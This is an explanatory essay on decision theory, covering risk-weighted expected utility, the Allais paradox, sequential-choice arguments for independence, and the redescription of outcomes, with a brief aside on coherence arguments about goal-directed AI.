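If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and utility equals money, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 0.25 × 100, or $25, instead of $50. A gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, and $2 or $4 with probability 1/4 each, has a mean of $2. Its risk-weighted value is 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.0625 × 2, or about $1.38. If p is the chance that a gamble pays at least some amount, p² is the chance that two independent plays both do, so the rule values the gamble at the average of the lower of the two payoffs.

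In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak borrows a character called Rhoda from the philosopher R. A. Briggs. Rhoda uses r(p) = p², so she gives three quarters of the weight to the worse outcome of an even bet. If she values money linearly, she therefore refuses to stake $1 on a coin toss to win $1. In a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, Arif Ahmed calculates that we could get her to accept the bet by adding 67 cents to the losing side, but would have to add $2 if we added it to the winning side instead.

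Rhoda can also have the Allais preferences. Suppose that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for her. She then scores L1 at 0.02 and L2 at about 0.012, and L3 at about 0.99 and L4 at 1. She values certainty highly because raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds about 0.02 to r, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only about 0.002. Her preferences also depend on her utility function. If her utility were equal to money, r(p) = p² would not penalise risk enough, and she would choose L3 over L4.

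The formula comes from the economist John Quiggin, who published it in 1982 as "anticipated utility". Economists call such rules rank-dependent, because the weight on an outcome depends on its rank among the option's possible outcomes as well as on its probability. Quiggin's rule takes the probabilities as given, while Buchak's uses the person's own degrees of belief. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, calls the two formally identical and says the difference is in their purpose. Quiggin was describing how people choose, whereas Buchak is saying how they may rationally choose.

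Risk-weighted expected utility never rejects a gamble that can't leave anyone worse off, unlike the mean minus half the variance. Because r never decreases, a better chance of a good outcome can't lower the score. Maximin is an extreme case of the rule, with r equal to 0 for every probability below 1. Easwaran generalises Buchak's rule by allowing infinite weights. The generalised rule can give the worst outcome priority over all the others and still rank a coin toss for £50 or £200 above a certain £50, which maximin does not.

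### Value, belief and attitude to risk

Besides the Allais paradox, Buchak supports her case with an example of two people who would both take $50 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much from the second $50 as from the first, but would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory can explain both choices only if the second $50 adds less utility than the first for each of them. This is true of Alice but, if utility measures how much someone values an outcome, false of Bob.

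One could answer that utility is just whatever quantity a person's choices maximise in expectation, so Bob's account of his own feelings doesn't matter. Buchak replies that the wrong explanation of one choice leads to wrong predictions about others. She cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who maximise expected utility and for whom extra money never becomes more valuable as they get richer. Suppose such a person would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or win $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000. Starting from $340,000, they must then also refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $4,000 or win $635,670, which hardly anyone would refuse. If Rhoda values money linearly, she refuses the small bet and accepts the large one, because she only needs the possible gain to be more than three times the possible loss.

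Buchak concludes that three attitudes shape preferences. Utility measures how much a person values each outcome, and probability measures how likely they think each event is. The risk function measures how far they will accept a risk of something worse in exchange for a chance of something better. She treats this third attitude as a policy for pursuing several possible goods when one can't be sure of getting them all, rather than as a belief about the world or a desire for more or less risk. Expected utility theory allows only one such policy, averaging.

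The three attitudes can also be inferred from different preferences. If someone prefers betting on one event to betting on another, they think the first is more likely. Their utilities can be inferred from which improvements and losses balance each other, among gambles that rank the events in the same order. Their risk function can be inferred from how much compensation they need elsewhere in a gamble for a worse result in its best event. By Buchak's representation theorem, preferences that satisfy her axioms determine the probabilities and the risk function uniquely, and utility up to its zero and unit. Richard Pettigrew has shown how to merge the risk function into a utility for more finely described outcomes, but Buchak calls the merged quantity a "muddle" of two attitudes.

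### Machina's local utility functions

Even without independence, it is possible to keep much of the mathematics of expected utility. Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, assumed only that preferences are smooth, meaning roughly that a rule's score changes gradually, without jumps or kinks, as the probabilities change. A smooth curve looks straight if we zoom in far enough. In the same way, a smooth rule is close to linear in the probabilities for small changes around any one lottery, as an expectation is everywhere. For each lottery F there is therefore a "local utility function" U, such that for any lottery G very close to F,

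score of G − score of F ≈ expected U under G − expected U under F.

The mean minus half the variance is a simple example. Around a lottery with mean m, its local utility function is

U(x) = (1 + m)x − x²/2.

The function depends on the lottery's mean, so it differs between lotteries with different means. A coin toss that pays 0 or 2 has a mean of 1, which gives U(x) = 2x − x²/2. Around a guaranteed payoff of 0.5, the function is 1.5x − x²/2.

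These functions explain why an even mixture of the toss and the certain 0.5 scores less than either, although the two tie. The local function around the toss assigns 1 to the toss and 0.875 to the certain amount, while the one around the certain amount assigns 0.625 to the certain amount and 0.5 to the toss. Shifting a little probability from either option towards the other therefore lowers the score. A single fixed function could never give both results, because shifting probability towards the option with the higher expected value would always raise the score.

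Machina proved that some tests from expected utility theory also apply to local utility functions. A person with smooth preferences always welcomes better chances of more money if and only if every local utility function is increasing. They dislike every increase in spread that leaves the mean unchanged if and only if every local function is concave, meaning each extra pound adds no more than the one before. The local functions for the mean m minus half the variance are all concave, but each falls once x exceeds 1 + m, which is why the rule can reject a gamble that can't leave anyone worse off.

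But a collection of local functions isn't a representation as an expectation. Machina says that someone who breaks independence has no "global" von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, gives a formula for the local functions of some common rules and notes that they don't stay the same under large changes in risk. Even close to F, the local function usually gives only an approximate ranking. To compare two distant lotteries, we have to add up the small changes along a path between them, using a new function at each point. Expected utility is the special case in which all the local functions are the same. Machina's result also doesn't cover discontinuous rules such as maximin, whose score can drop sharply when a tiny chance of a worse result appears.

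### Losses over a sequence of choices

The main objection to breaking independence concerns sequential choices. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, argued that only consequences should matter to a choice. If two decision problems offer the same possible consequences, a person should end up with the same ones in both, however the choice is split into stages. Partway through a problem, the person should also treat what remains as they would if it were a separate problem.

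Independence then follows with little further argument. Suppose someone prefers A to B, but prefers a mixture of B and C to a mixture of A and C in the same proportions. Chance first decides whether they get C, and if they don't, they choose between A and B. Before chance decides, their options are the same two mixtures, so they should plan to take B. But if they reach the choice, only A and B are left, so they should take A, which contradicts the plan.

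Rhoda's Allais preferences lead her into this conflict. Before the draw, she prefers the certain $1 million of L4 to L3. If she then learns that the ticket is one of the first 11, L3 gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which she scores at about 1.65, so she switches to L3. If she learns instead that it is higher than 11, both options pay $1 million and she doesn't mind which she has.

Ahmed supposes that someone like Rhoda can either receive this information for free before choosing or pay $1 to avoid it. She foresees that the information would lead her to take L3, which she currently ranks below L4. So she pays, takes L4 and ends up with $999,999. She could have had $1 million by accepting the information and taking L4 anyway.

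Buchak replies that information can mislead. If the ticket is number 1 and Rhoda learns that it is among the first 11, her confidence that L3 will pay $5 million rises from 10% to about 91%, so she gambles and gets nothing. Ahmed finds this defence strange, because Rhoda knows in advance that, whatever she learns, she will afterwards be glad to have the information, or at worst indifferent to it.

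Rhoda's loss depends on what she would prefer after learning about the ticket, and the Allais preferences alone don't settle that. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, constructs a case that avoids this problem and can be adapted to Allais's prizes. A fair coin is tossed. On heads, a person chooses between L3 and L4, with a $1 charge for L4. On tails, they choose between L1 and L2, with a $1 charge for L1. Someone with firm Allais preferences pays the dollar either way. Before the toss, this plan gives them a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus $1 in every case. Taking L3 on heads and L2 on tails gives the same chances of the same prizes without the charge.

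Buchak can't easily object that this comparison ignores attitudes to risk, since the risks are identical and she accepts an even stronger principle of dominance. So the argument depends mainly on Gustafsson's other premises. One is that a rational person never follows a plan when they prefer another available plan. Another is that rational preferences can't force anyone to break a requirement of rationality in any possible situation.

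The argument also needs further assumptions to reach the full axiom. Ruling out preference reversals isn't enough for an expected-utility representation, because mixing with a third lottery might turn a preference into a tie. Gustafsson excludes such ties, but only by also assuming completeness, transitivity and a stronger dominance principle. Other consistency requirements lead to weaker conclusions. In *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, Gul and Lantto (1990) defended three conditions on planning and showed that, for continuous preferences that favour better chances, each is equivalent to betweenness, which requires a mixture of two lotteries to rank between them. Rhoda violates even betweenness. If utility equals money, she is indifferent between a certain $25 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, but she values an even mixture of those two lotteries at only $18.75.

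### The reply from resolute choice

Whether Rhoda loses money depends on how she plans. Buchak distinguishes three methods. A naive chooser always takes the first step of whichever plan now looks best, without asking whether they will carry it through. A sophisticated chooser predicts their later choices and treats them as fixed. A resolute chooser settles on a plan and sticks to it, as the philosopher Edward McClennen recommended in 1990.

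Buchak agrees that naive choice is irrational for Rhoda. But a resolute Rhoda accepts the free information, takes L4 whatever she learns, and keeps her dollar. In Gustafsson's case, she chooses the plan without charges before the coin is tossed, and then follows it. Rhoda rejects Hammond's requirement that people treat the rest of a problem as a new one, because what she ought to do now depends partly on the plan she made earlier.

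Buchak also defends the sophisticated Rhoda who pays the dollar. That Rhoda can't choose at any single moment both to accept the information and to take L4, because her earlier self can't bind her later self. Buchak compares the two selves to two people who each do the best they can given what the other will do, but get a result they both like less than another they could have reached together. The result is unfortunate, but neither of them was irrational.

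Ahmed answers that foreseeing a choice doesn't remove the alternatives to it. He compares Rhoda to a man who would like one glass of wine, knows that one would lead to a second, and so drinks nothing. The man could have had just one glass, but his weakness of will kept him from it. Buchak concedes that anyone who accepts sophisticated choice, and also thinks it irrational to end up with less than one could have had, must reject her theory. Resolute choice may therefore be the safer defence if people can choose that way, but Ahmed cites John Broome's doubt that they generally can.

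Gustafsson (2022) renews the objection to resolute choice in a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments*, posing a dilemma. When the time comes to carry out the plan, a resolute person may still prefer to abandon it. If they carry it out anyway, they act against their own preferences, which is an odd way to pursue one's ends. Or their preferences may have changed to fit the plan, in which case they no longer have the preferences that resolute choice was supposed to defend. The dilemma is most persuasive to someone who thinks that only present preferences can justify an action. McClennen's followers can answer that having adopted a plan is itself a reason to carry it out.

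Hammond's 2022 paper restates his argument in terms of regret, by which he means recognising a mistake that was apparent in advance, not disappointment at bad luck. He proves that people can avoid such regret in every finite decision problem only if their preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. This rules out the Allais preferences. But the proof assumes that the later stages of a problem should be judged by the same standard as a new problem, and resolute choosers reject that assumption. The proof makes clearer what they must accept to hold their position, but it doesn't show that they can't accept it.

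Resolute choice raises another problem for Buchak's theory. If people choose whole plans, they would naturally evaluate many of life's gambles together, and then the risk function matters less. Suppose Rhoda values money linearly, and an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $25 to her. Two such independent gambles, valued as a package, are worth $31.25 each, and a hundred are worth about $47 each. As her plan covers more independent gambles, the value she puts on each approaches its mean of $50, which is what it would be worth to someone who maximised expected money.

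## The case that redescribing outcomes turns any rule into an expectation

The algebra that ruled out a fixed function for the Allais preferences relied on $0 having the same value in every lottery. But winning nothing after turning down a certain $1 million may be worse than winning nothing in a lottery that was always likely to pay nothing. Suppose someone values $1 million at 1, $5 million at 1.2 and an ordinary $0 at 0, but values "$0 after refusing a certain $1 million" at −2. The expected values are then 0.12 for L1, 0.11 for L2, 0.99 for L3 and 1 for L4. Choosing the lottery with the higher expected value in each pair therefore gives the Allais preferences.

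Philosophers use "redescription" to mean dividing outcomes more finely until the preferences can be represented as maximising an expected value. If nothing limits how finely we may divide outcomes, nearly every rule can be rewritten this way, so most of the dispute is about what the limits should be.

### Labelling every outcome with its option

The most thorough redescription adds to each outcome the name of the option that produced it, so that "£50" becomes "£50 from option A". If numbers can represent a rule's ordering of the options, we can assign each option's number to all of its outcomes. The option's expected value is then that same number, so expected value ranks the options exactly as the rule does. The earlier formula for maximin did this by scoring each outcome by the worst result in its option. When outcomes were just sums of money, the same outcome could score differently in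 different options, but once the option is part of the outcome, each outcome has a single score.

The outcomes of one option don't need equal scores. Suppose option A is a coin toss that pays £50 on heads and £200 on tails, option B is £110 for sure, and someone prefers B. If B scores 2, any scores for heads and tails that give A an expected value of 1 will fit this preference.

| Chance of heads | Score of "£50 from A" | Score of "£200 from A" | Expected value of A |
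|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In the top row, the person wants more money and thinks the coin is fair. In the middle row they would rather have £50 than £200, and in the bottom row they think heads is very likely. The preference for B fits all three descriptions equally well. Richard Pettigrew points out in the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* that the construction works with any probabilities, and that the options' own scores can be any numbers in the right order. Buchak calls the problem "belief and desire proliferation".

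Even this construction fails for a few orderings. The firm that minimises its chance of bankruptcy and then maximises its mean wealth ranks lotteries in an order that no numerical score can represent across all of them. Relabelling the outcomes can't help, because an expected value would itself be such a score.

We cannot use the construction to predict new choices, because each relabelled outcome belongs to only one option. Suppose we offer the same person option C, a coin toss for £60 or £190. The values of "£50 from A" and "£200 from A" don't constrain the value of "£60 from C", so C can go anywhere in the ranking. If the outcomes were plain sums of money, the person's value for £110 relative to £50 and £200 would determine how they must rank every lottery over those three amounts.

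The only remaining restriction is that the preferences form an ordering, and more relabelling can remove that too. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has circular preferences. If we treat "A when B was available" and "A when C was available" as different options, and do the same for B and C, there are six options and no circle. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss a related example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest takes the middle-sized of three slices of cake, but takes the smallest when the largest isn't on offer. These choices look inconsistent until we describe both as choosing "the second-largest slice".

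Baccelli and Mongin quote two decision theorists who noticed the danger early. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that under such a strategy "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints on redescription the theory is empty, both as a description of choices and as a standard for them.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts that any behaviour can be made to fit expected utility theory and sees no problem with this. He thinks the disagreement is largely verbal. Economists want to derive laws of consumer behaviour, so they need a utility function that depends only on material goods. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue goals, whatever they are, given one's information. For any behaviour, we can imagine someone whose only goal is to behave in just that way. This is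 a coherent use of the theory, but it makes a successful redescription uninformative. If every rule that produces a numerical ranking can be redescribed as maximising an expectation, then redescribing a rule this way doesn't distinguish maximin from the geometric mean.

The same construction appears in a debate about artificial intelligence. Some writers had argued that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility, since inconsistent preferences leave a system open to exploitation, and that such systems would therefore pursue goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every way of behaving maximises some utility function over complete histories of the world. We can assign 1 to the histories in which the system acts as it actually would, and 0 to all others. Even a robot that only twitches then maximises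 expected utility, so this property alone doesn't show that a system has goals in the ordinary sense. Katja Grace answered in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that a system which already cares about states of the world does worse by its own standards when its preferences about them conflict, and so has a reason to make them consistent. Another reply counts a system as goal-directed only if a simple utility function explains its behaviour much more briefly than a direct description would, which excludes the twitching robot.

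### Pettigrew's disciplined version

Pettigrew wants a redescription that still makes predictions. He wants one at all because he thinks the value a person places on an option should be their best estimate of the value it will turn out to have. Suppose there are two bets on a fair coin, one paying 100 units of utility on heads and the other paying 100 on tails. Someone who maximises expected utility values each bet at 50. Rhoda, whose risk function is r(p) = p², values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other 0. If we measure inaccuracy by squared error, the expected-utility maximiser's total is 50² + 50² = 5,000, and Rhoda's is 75² + 25² = 6,250. Rhoda's estimates are less accurate in total whether the coin lands heads or tails. Buchak stresses that this is a fault in a set of estimates, and doesn't mean that Rhoda will choose an option that is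 worse however the coin lands.

Redescription would make Rhoda's valuations into expectations after all. In the risk-weighted formula, u(xᵢ) appears once multiplied by r(Pᵢ) and once, with a minus sign, multiplied by r(Pᵢ₊₁), where Pᵢ is the chance of getting xᵢ or something better. (For the best outcome, the subtracted term is zero.) Collecting the terms for each outcome, and writing pᵢ for the probability of xᵢ, turns the formula into

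p₁s₁u(x₁) + … + pₙsₙu(xₙ), where sᵢ = (r(Pᵢ) − r(Pᵢ₊₁)) / pᵢ.

Each term is a product of three numbers, pᵢ, sᵢ and u(xᵢ), which we can group in two ways. Buchak groups pᵢ with sᵢ, so the outcome keeps its utility and receives an adjusted weight. Pettigrew groups sᵢ with u(xᵢ), so the outcome keeps its ordinary probability, sᵢu(xᵢ) becomes the value of getting xᵢ from this particular option, and the sum is an ordinary expectation.

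Buchak works through an example for Rhoda, with three outcomes whose utilities are 3, 5 and 6.

| | Worst | Middle | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance of this or better (P) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| r(P) = P² | 1 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Factor s | 0.51 / 0.3 = 1.7 | 0.33 / 0.3 = 1.1 | 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.4 |
| New value | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

The expectation of the new values is 0.3 × 5.1 + 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 4.14. The original risk-weighted formula gives 3 + 0.49 × 2 + 0.16 × 1, which is also 4.14.

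Unlike the trivial construction, this one does not let the theorist choose new values for each new option. Once we know Rhoda's probabilities, her risk function and how much she values getting each outcome for certain, the formula determines the value of every outcome in every option. The construction therefore makes exactly the same predictions as Buchak's theory. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, concludes that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can.

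### Too many utility functions, or none

Buchak had argued in *Risk and Rationality* that if redescription lets us assign the new values freely, too many utility functions fit, and if we impose enough restrictions to prevent this, no function fits consistently. The inconsistency comes from ties between outcomes. Suppose the middle outcome in the example consists of a 0.2 chance of a bicycle and a 0.1 chance of a guitar, each with a utility of 5. To calculate a separate factor for each, we have to list one as the lower.

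If the bicycle comes first, its factor is (0.49 − 0.25) / 0.2 = 1.2 and the guitar's is (0.25 − 0.16) / 0.1 = 0.9, so the bicycle is worth 6 and the guitar 4.5. If the guitar comes first, its factor is 1.3 and the bicycle's is 1, so the guitar is worth 6.5 and the bicycle 5. The new values therefore depend on the order, and Rhoda's preferences give no reason to choose one order over the other.

Pettigrew avoids the problem by pooling outcomes that have the same utility before calculating the factor. The bicycle and the guitar have a combined probability of 0.3, which gives a factor of 1.1 and a value of 5.5 for each. Pooling works because the two prizes together contribute 1.65 to the expectation, whichever comes first. Buchak accepts that this answers the dilemma, since it gives a consistent assignment without allowing many alternatives.

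Buchak's remaining objection concerns what the new values measure. In the example, the best outcome has the lowest new value, although Rhoda would rather have the best outcome for certain than the worst one for certain. This mismatch may be tolerable, because the new value reflects an outcome's probability and its place among the option's outcomes as well as the outcome itself. But the order of the new values also depends on the arbitrary choice of zero on the original scale.

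| Original utilities (worst, middle, best) | New values | New values from highest to lowest | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 | Middle, worst, best | 4.14 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 | Middle, best, worst | 1.14 |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 | Best, middle, worst | −0.86 |

All three rows represent the same preferences between options. The probability-weighted average of the factors is 1 in every option, so lowering every original utility by 3 lowers every option's expectation by 3. But it lowers the worst outcome's new value by 5.1 and the best outcome's by 1.2.

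If there is a fact about whether Rhoda prefers the best or the worst outcome of this gamble, the new values can't reflect it. Someone who thinks utilities only record preferences between options may be less troubled, since nobody can choose the best result of a gamble without taking the gamble. Buchak replies that even on that view the new values match no recognisable feature of Rhoda's preferences. Buchak's own three quantities do match such features, because we can infer each from a different kind of choice.

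### Caring how an outcome came about

Another objection is that redescription confuses means with ends. For Buchak, decision theory is about choosing means to ends, where options are the means and outcomes are the ends, so utility should attach to outcomes alone. Pettigrew answers in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* that when a safe option pays £50, the true outcome of choosing it is "£50 as a result of choosing safely". He also borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone must either kill one prisoner or let a firing squad shoot twelve, including that one. It isn't irrational, or even immoral, to think that prisoner's death is worse if one does the killing oneself.

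Buchak could allow this for moral choices and still insist that £50 has the same value however risky the lottery that produced it. Pettigrew sees no reason to treat the two cases differently. In the moral case, we can start from the value of the death when someone else causes it, then lower that value because of our own part in it. Similarly, Rhoda can start from the value of £50 for certain, which stands in for the value of the money alone, and adjust it for the risk in the option that produced it.

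Pettigrew also tries to explain the factors psychologically. On this account, a cautious person values the worst outcome of a gamble more than the same outcome received as a certain gift, because they were sure of getting at least that much and had a chance of more. They value the best outcome less than its certain equivalent, because getting it required luck. Someone still more cautious, with r(p) = p³, also values the middle outcome less than its certain equivalent, and its factor falls from 1.1 to 0.93.

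This interpretation depends on the same arbitrary zero. If the worst outcome has a utility of 3, multiplying by 1.7 raises it to 5.1. If we move the zero so that its utility is −2, multiplying by 1.7 lowers it to −3.4. So we can't tell from the formula whether a cautious person likes the worst prize more or less for having got it from a gamble. Pettigrew is still right that people can care about how an outcome arose, but his factors are doubtful evidence of what they care about.

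### When a difference may count

John Broome proposes limiting redescription by counting two outcomes as distinct exactly when some difference between them could make it rational to prefer one to the other. In the Allais choices, if it is rational to mind more about winning nothing after refusing a certain $1 million, then winning nothing after that refusal is a separate outcome, and the preferences violate no axiom. If it isn't rational, winning nothing is the same outcome in both cases, and the preferences are irrational. Independence can still rule out some preferences under Broome's rule, but we can't apply it until we have decided which concerns are rational.

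Broome argues that decision theorists can't avoid judgements of this kind. His chapter *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009) addresses the Humean view that no single preference is irrational. A moderate Humean adds that some patterns of preference, such as circular ones, are irrational. But if people may care about any difference, they can always redescribe the options so that their preferences are no longer circular, as in the example with A, B and C. The moderate view then becomes the extreme one, which permits every pattern. A later essay, *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018), defends the moderates by arguing that standard theory assumes the representation of a problem already captures everything relevant. That would leave less room for adding distinctions afterwards to justify a pattern.

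James Dreier also objected to Broome's rule, because a reason that could justify a pattern of choice may not be the reason that moved the person. A guest who takes the middle slice might never have thought of politeness. Buchak draws an alternative rule from Dreier's work, which splits outcomes only where the person actually has a preference between them. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the available rules but find it hard to apply, because someone making the Allais choices may have no clear view about whether one $0 differs from another. Schwarz's objection to Broome concerns a person who irrationally prefers one of two outcomes that reason requires them to value equally, and pays to get it. Broome's rule assigns both outcomes the same utility, so the person seems to be failing to maximise utility. Schwarz thinks it is more accurate to say that they are pursuing an irrational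 desire in a perfectly rational way.

Baccelli and Mongin object mainly that the redescriptions are often incomplete. The usual redescription of the Allais choices adds regret to L3's $0 on ticket 1. But someone who chooses L4 and then draws one of tickets 2–11 has missed out on $5 million, and may regret that as well. Once we include every regret, the Allais preferences follow only if the regrets have the right sizes. The redescription also protects the axiom by making it inapplicable to the two choices, whereas a good explanation would show why someone who makes one of them should also make the other. Baccelli and Mongin recommend a full theory of regret or disappointment instead. In their analysis, such a theory can preserve the axiom or reproduce the Allais preferences, but not both.

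Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, develop a theory in which an outcome includes what the other choice would have brought. One of their examples uses a formula from David Bell's work on regret. If a person receives y dollars and the other option would have paid z, the value is

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)),

where λ is a positive number that sets how quickly regret grows. They apply it to a variant of the Allais choices. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to a 0.8 chance of $4,000, but prefer a 0.2 chance of $4,000 to a 0.25 chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with all the chances cut to a quarter, so these preferences violate independence.

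With λ at 0.003 and separate draws for the two options, the certain $3,000 scores about 2,985 and the 0.8 chance of $4,000 about 1,580. In the other pair, the 0.2 chance of $4,000 scores about −820 and the 0.25 chance of $3,000 about −23,700. One fixed function therefore produces both choices, but it assumes enormous regret. With this λ, getting nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 has a value of about −163,000, where each dollar received adds 1.

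Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when outcomes are given the longer descriptions, although they may violate the axioms when outcomes are described only as amounts of money. Whether this avoids Baccelli and Mongin's dilemma depends on which set of outcomes the axioms should apply to.

In a criticism that Koch and colleagues answer, Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagined a choice between two games of Russian roulette, with a 1/6 and a 1/7 chance of death. Suppose we award one point if choosing the 1/6 game spares a life that the 1/7 game would have taken, but only half a point if choosing the 1/7 game spares a life that the 1/6 game would have taken. If the two results are independent, the 1/6 game has an expected score of about 0.12 and the 1/7 game about 0.07, so maximising the expected score means choosing the more dangerous game.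 Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers could describe a judge who must choose between releasing people before trial and demanding cash bail. Bail would prevent some rearrests and cause others, and a judge might reasonably give more weight to harm that the state causes than to harm it fails to prevent. Only a judgement about what is worth caring about can distinguish the roulette case, where this scoring looks absurd, from the bail case, where it looks sensible.

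### Chances and what might have been

Some preferences need a finer description of outcomes even if we accept Buchak's theory. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) discusses a problem that goes back to Peter Diamond. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims. Many people think it is better to toss a coin than to give the kidney directly to either patient. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", expected utility can't rank the coin toss above both direct choices, because an average can't exceed both of the numbers it averages. Risk-weighted expected utility can't do so either, because it never values a gamble above its best outcome.

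The difficulty disappears if the outcome includes what would have happened had the coin landed the other way. "Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it on tails" can be better than "Bob gets the kidney and would have got it anyway". If the first kind of outcome is worth 1 and the second is worth 0, whoever gets the kidney, then tossing the coin has an expected value of 1 and giving the kidney directly to either patient has an expected value of 0. Regret can be included in the outcome in the same way, since winning nothing is worse if one would certainly have won something by choosing differently.

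Bradley and Stefánsson think it isn't enough to add the word "fair" to an outcome, because the word doesn't explain what makes the lottery fair. In their account, fairness and regret both depend on how what happened relates to what might have happened. They build on the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that the proposition is true. They extend the theory to propositions about what would have been the case. Preferences over all these propositions must still satisfy Jeffrey's axioms. For example, if two propositions can't both be true, the value of "one or the other" must lie between their separate values.

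They call this maximising desirability and deny that it is maximising expected utility. The difference is partly terminological. They reserve "expected utility" for theories in which what might have been has no effect on the value of what happens, but their own formula is still a probability-weighted average over richer outcomes. They also argue against the narrower theory by proving that it requires a person to treat what would happen under one supposition as probabilistically independent of what would happen under an incompatible one. Reasonable beliefs can violate this requirement. If a prize is in exactly one of two boxes, anyone who learns that they would win by opening the left box can infer that they would lose by opening the right one.

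A person might also care about the chances themselves. Alice and Bob, in Buchak's example, both took a certain $50 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, but only Bob did so out of caution. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, separate such motives by assigning utility to chances as well as outcomes. A 50% chance of a prize then doesn't have to be worth half as much as the prize. They treat a dislike of risk as a desire about how chances are distributed, whereas Buchak uses a risk function to represent it as an attitude separate from desire. But the utilities assigned to chances need some limit, because a function that can assign any value to any distribution of chances can reproduce almost any ranking of lotteries.

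In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley examine a limit called Chance Neutrality, the principle that once we take as given whether something is true, its chance of being true should make no practical difference. They prove that if we add the Principal Principle, the principle that people should match their degrees of belief to the chances they know, the value of a lottery must be linear in its probabilities, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. To avoid that conclusion by valuing chances, one must hold that a chance can matter even when we know how things turned out. The kidney lottery is a persuasive example of this, because the patient who loses the toss did at least have a chance of living.

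### Moral theories as expectations

Moral theories raise the same problem, since many forbid acts that would have the best results. Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, proved that a very wide class of moral theories can be represented in terms of expected value. As Brian Hedden explains in *Does MITE Make Right?*, the theory must sort acts into finitely many categories, such as obligatory, permissible and wicked, and must at least partially rank those categories. There is then a function, the same for every agent, whose expectation ranks acts in line with their categories.

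The result is weaker than it sounds because, as Erik Carlson objected in 1995, the representation can lose some of the original theory's moral categories. Many people think that giving a large sum to charity is admirable but not required. Under a theory that requires maximising expected value, an act is permissible if it has the highest expected value and impermissible otherwise. Keeping the money is therefore wrong if giving it has a higher value, and giving is no longer especially admirable if the two are equal.

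Hedden adds a case in which the theory's judgements don't even form an ordering. Suppose someone can give $1,000 to charity online, give it by post so that it arrives later, or keep it. They aren't morally required to prefer either way of giving to keeping the money, but if they do give, they should choose the faster way. If the absence of a requirement counts as a tie, keeping the money ties with both ways of giving. In an ordering, the two ways of giving would then tie with each other, but the theory favours the faster one.

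Absolute prohibitions can violate the continuity axiom. If it is wrong to run any risk of murdering someone, even for a high chance of saving a life, then no gamble between murder and rescue is exactly as good as doing nothing. The firm that put avoiding bankruptcy before everything else broke the axiom in the same way. We could assign murder a value of minus infinity, but Hedden sees a problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is true and want to weigh several together. Even a slight suspicion that the prohibition is correct would then outweigh every other theory. He allows that each moral theory may fit some formal framework of its own, but doubts that a single framework can represent them all.

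## Changing the meaning of expectation instead of the outcomes

Instead of redescribing the outcomes, one can keep them and change how their expectation is calculated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm for combining them. It notes that rival theories generally replace or extend one or more of these. Chu and Halpern leave all three open in their generalised expected utility.

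### A sum of products with other ingredients

An ordinary expected value is a sum of utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Chu and Halpern keep this structure but replace its parts.

Plausibilities take the place of probabilities. They can be numbers, pairs of numbers or words such as "unlikely". The impossible event has the lowest plausibility and the certain event the highest, and making an event broader can't make it less plausible. Utilities don't have to be numbers either. An operation written ⊗ combines a plausibility and a utility into a "value", and another, written ⊕, combines two values into one. Finally, a relation on the values settles which are at least as high as which. If an option yields utility u₁ in event E₁, u₂ in event E₂ and so on, its generalised expected utility is

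(Pl(E₁) ⊗ u₁) ⊕ (Pl(E₂) ⊗ u₂) ⊕ …

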